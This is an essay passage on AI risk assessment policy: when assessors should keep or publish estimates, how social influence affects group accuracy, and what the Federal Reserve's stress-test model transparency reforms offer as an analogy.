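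Confidentiality for this reason should cover interview notes, early drafts and the names of the people who spoke, but not the final estimate, which the assessor should be ready to defend. An assessor can also publish a finding such as "staff rushed two of the six tests" without identifying who said so.

Protecting people from the consequences of a report doesn't always require secrecy, either. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the causes of air accidents, but the law bars people from using them as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

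### Independent estimates

Several assessors can produce a better estimate together than most of them could alone, because their errors partly cancel out. If they see one another's figures first, they may start making the same errors. A simple identity, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, shows how this works:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the estimates

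The spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 5 and three assessors estimate 1, 3 and 8. They then see one another's figures and revise their estimates to 3, 3.5 and 4.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates | 1, 3, 8 | 3, 3.5, 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3.5 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 9.67 | 2.42 |
| Spread | 8.67 | 0.17 |
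| Squared error of the average | 1 | 2.25 |

All three assessors' estimates moved closer to the true value of 5, but their average moved further from it. The assessor who started at 8 was too high, but was also the only one pulling the average up towards 5, and changed their estimate the most. If all three had moved halfway to the average of 4, the average would have stayed at 4. The narrow final range, 3 to 4, is also misleading. A reader would probably think the assessors had settled the question, although the true value is outside that range.

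Disagreement helps only if it comes from errors that cancel out. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* compares two groups estimating a quantity whose true value is 0. The first group's estimates are 12, −14 and 3, and the second's are 0, −2 and 1. Both averages miss by a third, but anyone who had to rely on a single member would much prefer the second group.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's estimates affected 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. Each group answered six questions, mostly about Switzerland, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times in a row. On two questions they saw only their own earlier answers. On two others they also saw the group's average after each round, and on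 the remaining two they saw everyone's answers. They earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

Their guesses varied so much that the researchers averaged them on a logarithmic scale. For the murder question, the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838 and the logarithmic average was 174, while the true number was 198. Published estimates of AI risk can also differ by orders of magnitude. If three assessors put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7% and the logarithmic average is 1%.

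When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their own answers fell sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider. Yet the students grew more confident in their answers.

The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that the individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues answered in *Reply to Farrell* (2011) that this was to be expected, since the identity requires the average individual error to fall if the spread falls and the group's error stays the same. Both sides were right, because Farrell was asking about the accuracy of individual students and the researchers about the accuracy of the group.

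Later work suggests that the experiment's result is less general than it looked. In 2017 Becker and Brackbill reported that social influence reliably improved a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where no one person has much more influence than the others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the result depended on the first guesses as well as the network. If a few extreme guesses distorted the initial average, groups did better when influence was concentrated in fewer people, because this could reduce the weight of those guesses. If the first guesses were closer to a bell curve, equal influence worked better. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already used a mathematical model to argue that the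 question of whether influence helps or harms in general is badly posed, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

Discussion among assessors could therefore make their joint estimate better or worse, and nobody can tell which without a record of what the assessors thought beforehand. This is a good reason to keep estimates secret until every assessor has answered. Three assessors studying the same model could each send a sealed figure to a registrar by an agreed date. The registrar would publish all three figures the next day, and the assessors could then read one another's reasoning and publish revised figures beside the originals. Without a fixed date, one late assessor could keep the other two estimates secret indefinitely.

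Permanent secrecy is much harder to justify. Once the assessors have recorded their answers, publication can't make those answers less independent. Publication can influence the next assessment, and Lorenz and colleagues suspect that open decision-making unavoidably causes some loss of diversity. But secrecy from the public doesn't keep assessors independent of one another. A company could show one assessor another's private report, and the two might then agree for reasons that no outsider could detect.

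### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

Publishing a method can also lead people to copy it, which was one of the Federal Reserve's reasons for keeping its bank models secret. The US central bank tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It runs each bank's data through its own models, and the projected losses help determine how much capital the bank needs. It publishes each bank's results in June, but for years it released only partial descriptions of the models.

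In 2017 the Federal Reserve said it didn't want to disclose everything because banks could rearrange their business to get better results without becoming safer. They might also crowd into the same assets, or copy the official models instead of developing their own ways to find risks. Suppose the official model predicts losses of 8% on one kind of loan and 4% on another, when both would lose 8%. A bank that replaced $10 billion of the first kind with the second would cut its projected loss from $800 million to $400 million and be no safer. If every large bank did the same, they would all be short of capital in the same recession.

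Banks argued that they couldn't plan around requirements they didn't understand. According to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit complained that the Federal Reserve's opaque stress test models produced volatile results. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) then proposed to publish full documentation of the models every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* notes that the models would be public for the first time, and that critics feared this would encourage gaming.

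In February 2026, the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing stress-test capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider public comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the delay would give it a chance to correct any deficiencies in the models. Officials could not easily have done this with public help if no outsider had been able to read the models. The board approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

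The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and therefore the banks. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets. Appel wants the Fed to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would remove much of the incentive to game the tests, though supervisors would then need another way to set the requirements. It is too early to know whether Barr is right, but his warning would gain support if banks moved into assets whose risks the published models underestimate.

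The whole dispute has been about the method and the scenarios. The Federal Reserve was already publishing its estimate for each bank while it kept its models secret, and the law requires it to publish at least a summary. An AI regulator could likewise publish its estimates and withhold any scoring details that companies could exploit, although it would then have less outside help finding its mistakes.

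### When to withhold the headline estimate

The best reason to withhold a headline estimate is to keep other assessors' judgments independent, but this applies only until they have answered. The danger of misuse can also justify a delay if the figure would direct attackers to a weakness the company is still repairing. If the company can't repair it, the assessor could publish one figure for several models so that attackers can't tell which is the most vulnerable.

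Trade secrecy occasionally justifies withholding an estimate as well, for example if the figure would reveal that an unreleased model exists or has an ability that rivals didn't know was possible. Publishing a range or delaying briefly will usually be enough to protect the secret, and a regulator can have the exact figure immediately. The need to protect tests and candid interviews justifies withholding only details.

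None of these reasons stops a company that has already called its risk "low" from defining the word.
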